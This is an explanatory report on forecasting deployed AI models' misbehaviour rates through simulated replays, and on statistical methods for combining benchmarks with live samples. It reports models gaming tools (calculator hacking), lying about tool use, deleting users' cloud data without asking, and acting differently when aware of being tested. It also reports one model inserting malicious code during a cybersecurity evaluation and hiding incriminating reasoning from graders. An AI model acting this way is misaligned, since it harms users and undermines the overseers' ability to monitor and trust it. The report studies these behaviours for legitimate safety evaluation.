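When a behaviour's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time across all tracked behaviours. For the kinds of disallowed content that Challenging Prompts also covers, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts.

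The simulation made 12 correct predictions out of 13 (92%) and Challenging Prompts made 7 (54%), a difference of only five cases. Three of those five concerned extremism. Every model had passed all the challenging prompts on extremism, so that test predicted no change, which the researchers counted as a miss. Without those three cases, the score is 9 out of 10 for the simulation and 7 out of 10 for Challenging Prompts. Counting them seems fair, because a test that every model passes can't show that a rate is about to rise, but much of the simulation's lead comes from this one category.

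### The guess that nothing changes

Forecast and realised rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale across 60 combinations of behaviour and model. Some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, so any method that roughly separates common behaviours from rare ones will get a high correlation. For the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88, while using GPT-5.2's old rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

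The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

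The results didn't support the team's main registered hypothesis that the simulation would forecast better than a guess of no change. The researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the number of flags they later counted. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favours a method that predicts no change. The simulation came closer than that method on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on three of the other nine. This comparison is helpful but somewhat unfair, because predicting no change is by definition wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 on every behaviour in the first group. Nobody knows before a release which behaviours will be in that group.

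The simulation also estimated rates better than Challenging Prompts did for six of nine kinds of disallowed content (p = 0.047). The researchers found an error in their Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes, and correcting it raised the p-value from 0.006. They say the result shouldn't count as confirmatory.

A company deciding whether to release a model may still prefer the simulation, because it would never get a warning of a problem by assuming that nothing will change. Lying about tools became three times as common with GPT-5.4, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. But a company will only act on a prediction it trusts, and it would be hard to know in advance that this one was more reliable than the prediction for calculator hacking.

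### The 21-fold miss

Calculator hacking means that the model does a sum with its web browser tool and behaves as if it had searched for something. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. It also predicted a large fall from GPT-5.2's rate, but the rate tripled.

To find out where such errors came from, the researchers ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own users. The ratio of the forecast to the real rate then splits into two factors:

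$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}$$

The factor $r(5.4 \to 5.4)/r(5.4)$ is the environment error. The model and its users are the same in the numerator and denominator, so any difference comes from how well the simulation imitates ChatGPT. The factor $r(5.4 \to 5.2)/r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ is the prompt error. The model and the simulation are the same, and only the source of the conversations differs. If the environment halves a rate and the older conversations double it, the errors cancel and the forecast is right by luck.

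Differences between the replay environment and ChatGPT caused most of the largest errors. If the environment had imitated ChatGPT perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed. If they are right, this is encouraging, because a company can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what people will type.

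The small prompt error is somewhat surprising, since people adapt their requests to the product they use. Between neighbouring GPT-5 models, this adaptation seems to have mattered less than the flaws in the simulation, but it could matter much more when a release adds a major new tool. The rate of the typical behaviour also varied more during one model's time in ChatGPT than between one model and the next, although updates to the system prompt may explain some of this. The researchers had sampled conversations from a long period, and now think the most recent ones would have given better forecasts.

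The researchers also tested whether the auditor could find a misbehaviour that wasn't on the list. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the auditor would have found it in a simulation of that model. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about.

For GPT-5.4, an audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. In a sample of about 700,000 conversations, any behaviour that occurs at a rate of at least 0.003% would almost certainly appear ten times or more. The researchers concluded that no new kind of misbehaviour was that common, assuming their auditor never misses one that appears at least ten times.

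### Whether a replay looks like a test

To find out whether replay reduces evaluation awareness, Williams and colleagues collected transcripts of GPT-5.2 from real ChatGPT conversations, replays and traditional tests. The traditional tests included alignment evaluations and benchmarks for coding and mathematics. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 then judged whether each transcript came from a test.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests were labelled as tests, compared with 5.38% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the replays.

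The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for unprompted signs that it was aware of being tested. It mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of transcripts from alignment evaluations, depending on the group of tests, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. The rates in replays were again much closer to those in real use than the rates in traditional tests were, and stayed within a factor of 2.6 of real use on every measure.

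The traditional tests were easy to recognise. The detector's reasoning often cited signs such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Better-disguised tests might be much harder to recognise, as the UK institute's simulated coding sessions were. Some of the 5.38% are also understandable mistakes, because people do ask ChatGPT for help with schoolwork or test what it can do.

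### Replaying the work of coding agents

Replay is much harder when the model acts as an agent. A coding agent may read files, change them and contact other computers hundreds of times in one task. An unreleased model can't do the task without tools, but if it uses them on live systems, it could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI's solution is to have another language model simulate the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's employees. The simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. To check the realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids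 and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### Forecasts in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI has used replay in several system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies in ChatGPT would potentially violate the harassment policy. This estimate leaves out the effect of ChatGPT's other safeguards, so users should see a lower rate. OpenAI called the method experimental and warned that its estimates sometimes had significant biases.

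In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI explained that it could not fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with the real rates because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. The improvements were probably worthwhile, but this method is accountable only if developers check their forecasts after release. OpenAI could have kept a copy of the old simulation for that purpose.

The GPT-5.6 forecasts for coding were more informative. Replays of employees' tasks suggested that the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would more often take actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its employees' actual use of the model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the replay rate at about one task in 400, and calls this less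 comforting than OpenAI's description of the rate as low.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol with its successor, Astra, on 54,218 employee tasks. Astra received 34 flags for actions this serious or worse, and Sol received 73. The difference is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. But Sol's rate here was 0.135%, about half the rate in its own system card. OpenAI had since changed its list of misbehaviours and used different tasks. A replay rate is therefore hard to interpret without details of the sample and the grader, but a comparison of two models on the same tasks is more reliable.

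The card also reports that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. This makes Astra's improvement harder to interpret. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But that comparison would still include any tasks in which Astra was aware of being evaluated and its reasoning didn't show it.

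A judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, mistook Astra's replay for the real session 42.6% of the time, which OpenAI considers a more informative measure of realism. This rate shows how convincing the replays were to the judge, but not how convincing they were to Astra.

The grader also relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information. Some of the fall in flags could therefore be because Astra reveals less in its reasoning. This is probably a bigger problem for subtle behaviours, such as concealing uncertainty, than for deleting someone's files, which a grader can see in the action itself.

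The financial company Nubank also tests with simulations before release. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that Nubank's developers run customer-service agents through simulated conversations in batches of 100, which take under ten minutes. The simulations have caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. Nubank uses them to choose which versions to try on customers, but still bases its release decisions on the results of those trials.

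### Replays that outsiders can run

Researchers outside a company don't have its recent conversations, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answer 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which dates from 2023 and 2024. The estimates from these replays differed from the real ChatGPT rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent private conversations. Using the WildChat estimates to predict which of two models would do better on a given behaviour gave the right answer 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

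Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When the grader couldn't see it, the average error for the honesty-related behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1. The difference could be due to chance, but some behaviours are defined by what the reasoning contains. Fabricated facts, for example, are statements that the model presents as true after indicating in its reasoning that they aren't.

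Sheahan and Carroll repeated the WildChat test with five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between estimated and real rates. The errors were much larger for behaviours involving tools and long tasks, such as claiming to be working in the background. This makes sense because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting.

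Researchers can also use public conversations to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply contained anything misaligned. They compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests for serious misbehaviour in invented conversations. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, which put 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order.

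The methods agree remarkably well given how different they are, but it isn't clear what this means. A model's behavior in ordinary chats may help predict how it would behave when the stakes are high. Or, as Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge, Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as made-up facts. The results could also be biased because an OpenAI model judged OpenAI's models. Using OpenAI's o3 as the judge barely changed the order, but the two judges may share a bias.

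WildChat also may not work as well for other companies' products. Its users were talking to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI checked the estimates only against ChatGPT. Google or Anthropic could run the same check on their users' private conversations and publish the errors without the conversations.

### Conversations and failures that replay misses

Williams and colleagues' main forecasts exclude ChatGPT's temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample therefore has no conversations in which someone uploads a medical report and asks what it means. People may also choose a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive, in which case the sample has too few of the conversations where a bad answer could do the most harm.

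Each replay also ends after one reply. If the new model refuses a dangerous request, the simulation can't show whether it would have given in after the user argued. Some of the sampled conversations already contain such arguments, but those users were arguing with the old model. The researchers say that simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve their estimates in preliminary experiments. This may be true of average rates, but single-reply replays may still miss failures that build up over a long conversation.

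Like any random sample, a replay will usually miss very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for it could help, but not if the failure depends on a new ability that nobody had a reason to ask about before.

Targeted tests can create situations that seldom arise in past conversations. For the Astra system card, the UK's AI Security Institute gave the model difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs where the instructions didn't specify whether internet use was allowed, Astra took malicious actions outside the task, such as trying to slip harmful code into other people's software. The replays of employees' coding tasks produced no flags at the highest severity level.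 Both results can be right, because OpenAI's employees rarely give a model that kind of opportunity. However, Astra often considered that the institute's environment might be simulated, which weakens the institute's result.

A replay also can't show whether the new answer would have helped, because the original user never sees it. All 20 tracked behaviours are faults that a grader can look for, so a grader could pass a new version of the email declining the wedding invitation even if the user still couldn't use it. To learn whether the new reply helped, a company would have to show it to the user, who may already have sent a different email.

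## Statistical methods for combining benchmarks and live samples

Combining benchmark scores with a sample of live use can often give a better estimate than either gives alone. The four main methods each assume something about how the two kinds of data are related, and if that assumption is false, the estimate can be wrong even if it is precise.

### Reweighting benchmark scores to match use

Suppose a model scores 95% on summaries, 80% on translations and 60% on legal questions. With equal weights the average is 78.3%. If 20% of real requests are for summaries, 30% for translations and 50% for legal help, the average that reflects use is

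$$\hat{L} = \sum_k w_k s_k = 0.2 \times 95\% + 0.3 \times 80\% + 0.5 \times 60\% = 73\%$$

where $w_k$ is a task type's share of use and $s_k$ is the model's score on it. The order of two models can change too. A rival that scores 85%, 78% and 70% is slightly behind with equal weights, at 77.7%, but ahead with the usage weights, at 75.4%.

Reweighting usually makes an estimate somewhat less precise. If the test has 100 questions of each type, the first model's standard error rises from 2.2 points to 2.8, because half of the estimate now depends on the 100 legal questions. An evaluator who knows the shares in advance can write more legal questions.

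Reweighting assumes that, within each type of task, the model does as well on real requests as on test questions. When users leave out details that the test questions include, such as that they take warfarin, no choice of weights will reveal the resulting failures. Reweighting corrects the mix of tasks, but it doesn't account for how the product's memory or web search affects the answer, or for what the user does with the answer.

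Evaluators also have to choose which weights to use. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, cite an estimate that topics like maths and coding take up 39.7% of benchmarking effort, while the related occupations make up 3.5% of US jobs. But jobs and chatbot use are distributed differently. In one Anthropic dataset, nearly two-thirds of high-use prompts concern technical assistance, according to *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025). A company measuring its product's current performance should weight by current requests, while a government interested in the whole economy might prefer to weight by jobs. Even then, sources can conflict, as ChatGPT's logs and the survey by Bick and colleagues did about editing.

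Wan and colleagues grouped real queries by type of work. They searched 4.5 million public conversations and built a 50-query test for each of 143 work activities. gpt-oss-120b tied for first among ten models on 500 random queries from the same data, but its average score across the 143 activities was clearly the highest. Weighting the activities equally may not fully explain the difference, because the 143 tests contain 7,150 queries, which makes a tie less likely, and the researchers had filtered out low-quality and non-work queries.

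Those 143 activities are only 6.9% of the 2,087 in the US government's list. Wan and colleagues estimate that even an exhaustive search would find enough queries for only 38.6%. They wrote synthetic queries for the rest. On 20 activities with both kinds, model rankings from synthetic and real queries had an average correlation of 0.67, so the synthetic queries are a usable but imperfect substitute.

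Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to safety tests in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of a benchmark's self-harm requests, and such requests make up about 0.05% of WildChat. The estimated rate of self-harm requests that the model fails to refuse is therefore 0.0011% of all queries, or about one in 90,000.

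Two of the paper's four worked results don't match its formula. The paper reports 1.15% for violence and extremism and 0.12% for sexual content, but the formula gives 0.15% and 0.90%, which reverses their order. The error doesn't affect the underlying idea, which has other problems. A benchmark prompt about violence may ask for help with an attack, while many WildChat messages under the same label may be fight scenes for a story. Prevalence also depends heavily on the collection, as the gap between WildChat and ShareGPT showed. The formula also counts every non-refusal as equally harmful.

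### Correcting many automated labels with a few human ones

A grader model can label 100,000 conversations cheaply, but it makes mistakes. People are more reliable and might manage 1,000. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to use both. People label a random sample of $n$ conversations. The grader labels the same sample and also a much larger one of $N$. The estimate is

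$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[f(X_j) - Y_j\right]$$

where $f$ is the grader's label and $Y$ is the human one. The first term is the grader's rate on the large sample, and the second is its average error on the small one.

Suppose the grader flags 4.0% of the 100,000 conversations. In the random 1,000, it flags 4.2% and people flag 6.0%, so the grader's rate is 1.8 percentage points too low. The corrected estimate is 4.0% + 1.8% = 5.8%.

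The standard error depends on how often the grader and the people disagree. Say they disagree on 3% of the 1,000, made up of 24 failures that the grader missed and 6 false alarms. Then

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0297}{1{,}000} + \frac{0.0384}{100{,}000}} \approx 0.0055$$

or 0.55 points, compared with 0.75 from the human labels alone. To get the same precision without the grader, people would have to label about 1,900 conversations, so the 100,000 automated labels are worth roughly 900 human ones. More automated labels would add very little. Nearly all of the remaining error comes from the small sample, and ten million automated labels would bring the standard error down only to 0.54.

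Unlike the grader-error correction used for rare diseases, this method doesn't use error rates from another collection of conversations, but it treats the human labels as correct. If the labelers don't check citations, the estimate will leave out invented citations.

A poor grader can make the standard error larger than it would be with no grader. If the grader in the example disagreed with people on 8% of the sample, the standard error would be 0.89 points. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a tuning parameter that reduces the grader's influence when its labels are inaccurate. With the same flag rates, tuning would bring the standard error back to about 0.74 points, roughly what it would be without the grader.

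Graders this weak are common when the question is a matter of taste. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 picked the same answer as the human voter in 68.34% of Arena comparisons. For two evenly matched models, using such labels would raise the standard error of the win rate by about 13% without tuning and lower it by about 7% with tuning.

Graders also do better on some questions than on others. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, contrast checking an answer about the capital of France with checking one about the best way to cook a hamburger. They split the conversations into types, correct and tune the grader separately for each type, and combine the results, weighted by each type's share of use. People can then spend more time on the types the grader handles badly.

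The method's main assumption is that the 1,000 conversations people read are a random sample of all the conversations the estimate is meant to cover. Often they aren't, because a company may let people read only the conversations of users who agreed to it. If those conversations are tamer, the grader may miss fewer failures in them than in the rest. Suppose the grader flags 4.2% of the conversations people read, and people flag 4.6%. The estimate would be 4.4% with a narrow margin of error, even if the true rate for all users were 5.8%.

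*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem, in which raters skip sensitive material. One remedy is to give more weight to the kinds of conversation that are seldom rated. But if only one distressing conversation in 20 is rated, each rated one counts 20 times, and a single mistaken label can shift the result. Guerdan and colleagues therefore also train a model to predict human ratings, partly from the scores of a language model that plays raters of different ages and backgrounds. The combined estimate is valid if either the weights or the predictions are good enough. In simulations, it withstood more sampling bias than standard versions of the method. It still depends on users who consent and users who don't rating the same conversation alike when their recorded characteristics match, so an unrecorded difference between the two groups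 could bias it.

### Oversampling risky situations and weighting back

Labelling 1,000 random conversations reveals little about a failure that occurs once in 2,000. Evaluators can instead sample more heavily where failures are likely, then correct the estimated failure rate for the uneven sampling.

Suppose a product has a million conversations, and a cheap filter marks 10,000 of them as risky. People read 1,000 of the risky ones and find 50 failures, then read 1,000 of the other 990,000 and find none. Dividing 50 by 2,000 would give a failure rate of 2.5%, which is far too high. The correct calculation divides each failure by its conversation's chance of being picked:

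$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for a failure and $\pi_i$ is the chance of selection. A risky conversation had a one in ten chance, so each of the 50 failures counts as ten. The estimate is therefore 500 failures in a million conversations, or 0.05%. A random sample of 2,000 would probably have contained only one failure, and the evaluator would have learned much less about what the failures look like.

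The estimate is weakest for the group that looked safe. A single failure there would count as 990 and triple the estimate to about 0.15%. Even if a sample of 1,000 contains no failures, the rule of three allows a failure rate of up to 0.3% in that group, six times the overall estimate. Oversampling therefore measures the failures that the filter can spot, but a large sample of ordinary conversations is still needed to show that there are few others. The estimate does not cover conversations that had no chance of selection, such as deleted ones.

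When a test set contains a higher proportion of rare cases than the full data, failing to reweight the results can make a useless model look competent. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) tests whether models can identify illicit transactions, which make up 0.1232% of the full data, using a smaller set with a much higher proportion of them. On the smaller set, 32.8% of the transactions that GPT-OSS-20B flagged were illicit. After reweighting to match the full data, the figure was 0.1182%, slightly worse than picking transactions at random. Reweighting also changed which model ranked first.

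Evaluators can oversample a model's answers as well as its inputs. A model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply on the thousandth attempt, because its answers vary by chance. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave several models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when it answered each one 10,000 times.

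Errors by the automated judge could account for some of that increase. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would get at least one false flag. But the same judge flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of requests to another model, Olmo-3-7B, so its error rate is probably below one in 10,000, unless Llama's refusals are harder to judge.

To avoid generating so many answers, Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They sample $k$ answers from it and weight each one by how likely the original model was to produce it:

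$$\hat{Q} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{q_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

where $h$ is 1 if the answer is harmful. If the unsafe version is 100 times as likely as the original to write a certain answer, that answer counts for a hundredth. The estimates matched those from brute force with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

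This works only if the unsafe version can produce every answer that the original could. It also requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders have only for open-weight models. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that leaves the model unchanged and devotes more of the sampling to promising half-written answers.

Both methods estimate the risk for a given request. To estimate the rate of harm in live use, an evaluator also needs to know how often people make such requests and how they word them. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

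### Predicting live rates from past benchmark scores

A company that has released several models can fit a line relating their benchmark scores to their live failure rates, then use the next model's benchmark score to predict its live failure rate. This works as long as the relationship between the two stays the same, even if the benchmark doesn't resemble live use.

Williams and colleagues used this method to turn the results of OpenAI's Challenging Prompts test into forecasts for GPT-5.4. For each kind of disallowed content, they fitted

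$$\log q = \alpha \log x + \beta$$

to GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, where $x$ is the share of test prompts that produced an unsafe answer and $q$ is the live rate. The table shows four of the nine results, with live rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Unsafe on the test, three earlier models | Unsafe on the test, GPT-5.4 | Predicted live rate | Actual live rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 9.1%, 14.5%, 9.1% | 16.9% | 12.1 | 13.7 |
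| Violent wrongdoing | 1.8%, 4.1%, 2.1% | 2.9% | 23.7 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4%, 16.3%, 7.7% | 0.0% | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0%, 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1 | 4.6 |

Seven of the nine predictions were within a factor of about two, which is respectable for so little data. The method failed in the other two cases. For non-violent wrongdoing, the line was based on unsafe-answer rates of 7.7% to 16.3% on the test, but GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers. Extending the line to nearly zero gave a prediction 16 times too low. For extremism, all three earlier models had passed every test prompt, so there was no variation to fit a line to.

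The prediction for violent wrongdoing was closer, but it relied on a dubious relationship between test and live results. GPT-5.1 did worst on those prompts but had the lowest live rate of the three models. The fitted slope of about −0.6 implies that doubling the failures on the test would cut live misbehaviour by about a third. This is hard to believe, and adding a fourth model might well have reversed the slope.

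Three models are too few to tell whether a line relating benchmark scores to live results fits by chance. Fitting the line requires estimating two parameters, which leaves only one degree of freedom for estimating how far models scatter around it. A 95% prediction interval therefore extends 12.7 standard errors in each direction. With ten models it would extend 2.3, but by the time a company has released ten, the product and its users will have changed too.

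Some live failures may also have no counterpart on the benchmark. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites error-prone models whose benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable ones. Because the scores are similar, a line fitted to them could not distinguish the two groups.

### Monitoring a limit over time

Regulators and companies often care less about the exact rate than about whether it has passed some limit. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), a position paper, proposes treating audits of released systems as a statistical problem in which auditors set limits on unfair or unsafe behaviour and keep estimating the risk that the system has broken them. It doesn't supply a new test.

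Vadlamani and colleagues stress that the limit needs an exact definition. Their example is COMPAS, a tool used in US courts to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool's false alarm rate differed by race. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated across groups, and each side's analysis supported its own definition of fairness. A limit of "1% unsafe medical advice" would lead to a similar dispute unless the auditor first defined the grading rule and the set of conversations that count.

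Repeated checking also makes false alarms more likely. Suppose the true rate is exactly at the limit, and an auditor tests a new sample every week with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is $1 - 0.95^{52}$, or 93%. Adding each week's data to the old data doesn't solve this. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that an auditor who keeps checking an ordinary p-value as data accumulate is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

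They use a method called an e-process, which works like a bet. Suppose the limit is 1% and the auditor suspects a rate of 2%. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar. Each failure doubles the balance, because failures are twice as likely at 2% as at 1%, and each success multiplies it by 0.98/0.99. If the true rate is 1%, the bet is fair, since

$$0.01 \times 2 + 0.99 \times \frac{0.98}{0.99} = 1$$

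The auditor raises the alarm if the balance ever reaches $20. If the bets are fair, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20, so the false-alarm rate is at most 5% however often the auditor checks. If the true rate is 2%, the alarm sounds after about 800 conversations on average, or four weeks at 200 a week.

This simple version can miss violations or detect them late. At a true rate of 1.2%, which is over the limit, the balance tends to shrink, as it does at any rate below about 1.44%. A good record also delays the alarm. After a year at 0.5%, the balance would be so small that a jump to 2% would take nearly two years to detect. The auditor could start again with a new dollar every quarter, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm, up to 5%. Zhou and colleagues describe versions that adjust the bet as data come in and others that test for a change at an unknown date.

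The limit should also include a tolerance for small changes. No two months have exactly the same failure rate, so a test for any change at all will find one if the sample is large enough. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) builds such a tolerance into tests for outsiders who can only send queries and read the answers.

Zhou and colleagues developed their method for auditors who choose each case based on the previous one, for example by asking more about drug interactions after finding one mistake. In some of their experiments, 20 cases were enough for a firm conclusion about whether some sizeable group of requests falls below a standard. Cases chosen this way can't be used to estimate the average failure rate, because the auditor was looking for failures. The same caution applies to live votes when a platform uses earlier votes to decide which models to compare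 next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most work on combining votes with automated judges assumes that platforms don't do this.

### Whether to publish a single score

People choosing a product want to know which is best, and they can't tell that from a table of 40 figures. A hospital that has to buy one system will weigh safety against usefulness whether or not it writes the weights down, but if it does, others can at least object to them. A combined score with weights fixed in advance also makes it harder for a company to advertise only the measures on which it came first.

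The weights in a combined score can determine which product ranks higher. Suppose product A succeeds in 90% of conversations and gives dangerous advice in 0.2%, while product B succeeds in 85% and gives dangerous advice in 0.01%. A's success rate is 5 percentage points higher and its rate of dangerous advice is 0.19 points higher, so A ranks higher if one dangerous answer counts as much as 20 ordinary failures, but B ranks higher if it counts as much as 30. Statistical methods can't determine which weight is right. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels they use.

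Combining scores makes most sense when they estimate the same quantity. Pooling two random samples of the same month's logs, graded by the same rule, can reduce the error. But averaging the failure rate from random conversations with the rate from conversations that users chose to rate doesn't estimate the failure rate of any particular set of conversations.

An average can also hide the failures that matter most. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends publishing the spread across tasks and the risk of serious failures alongside an average weighted by use. That seems a sensible compromise. A single score is useful for a particular decision, such as choosing a chatbot for a school, if its publisher states the weights and gives the separate results so that others can apply their own weights. Serious harms are better handled as a limit that a product has to meet, so that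 good translation can't offset dangerous medical advice.

### Tracing a disagreement between measures

When two measures disagree, an evaluator can change the inputs, the system and the judge one at a time to find out why. Suppose a benchmark gives a success rate of 90% and users' ratings give 70%. The evaluator fills in the steps between them:

| Inputs | System | Judge | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
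| Benchmark questions | Model alone | Grader | 90% |
| Real requests | Model alone | Grader | 78% |
| Real requests | Product | Grader | 80% |
| Real requests | Product | Users | 70% |

Here the real requests lower the rate by 12 points, the product raises it by 2 and the users lower it by 10. The benchmark's developers should therefore look at what real requests contain that the benchmark's requests don't. The product's features are a less likely cause of the drop, although the 2-point gain could be noise. With 400 different conversations in each row, the standard error of that difference would be nearly 3 points. Giving the model and the product the same 400 requests would usually reduce the standard error.

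Outsiders can rarely fill in every row. They may have to use real requests from WildChat or from volunteers, in which case part of the 12-point drop could be due to who volunteered.

The last step needs the most care, because users rate only some conversations. Before concluding that users are harsher than the grader, the evaluator should run the grader on the same conversations that users rated. If it passes 80% of all conversations but only 71% of the rated ones, the users' and grader's pass rates nearly match, and most of the 10-point gap comes from which conversations people chose to rate. If it passes 80% of the rated ones too, the evaluator should read the cases that the grader passed and the user didn't. Some will be correct answers that the user disliked, and others will be like the wedding email, where the user had information that the grader had no access to.

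## How a monitoring network would use both

To find out why results differ between measures, evaluators need accounts on the real products, users who will share and rate their conversations, and experts who can check the answers. They also have to repeat the work as the products change. One organisation would struggle to do this in several languages, but a network of independent bodies, one in each country, could share the questions and the grading rules. No such network exists yet, though governments and researchers have built parts of one.

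### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST's ARIA programme has already combined fixed tests with observation of people. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot to which five organisations submitted seven applications. Each application had to do at least one of three tasks: discuss a television series without spoilers, plan meals around someone's diet, or plan a trip. These were harmless stand-ins for riskier tasks. Spoilers, for example, represented private or dangerous information that an application should withhold.

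In model testing, the evaluators ran a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the applications break their rules. In field testing, people used an application until they had the information they needed and then filled in a questionnaire. Annotators labelled 508 of the resulting dialogues.

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) turned the results for three applications into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. The table gives some of the scores NIST (2025) published. The field testing score is the average of the last two columns.

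| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Field testers' own view | Annotators' view of field sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 1.67 | 3.06 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 5.00 | 3.58 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 2.03 | 3.56 |

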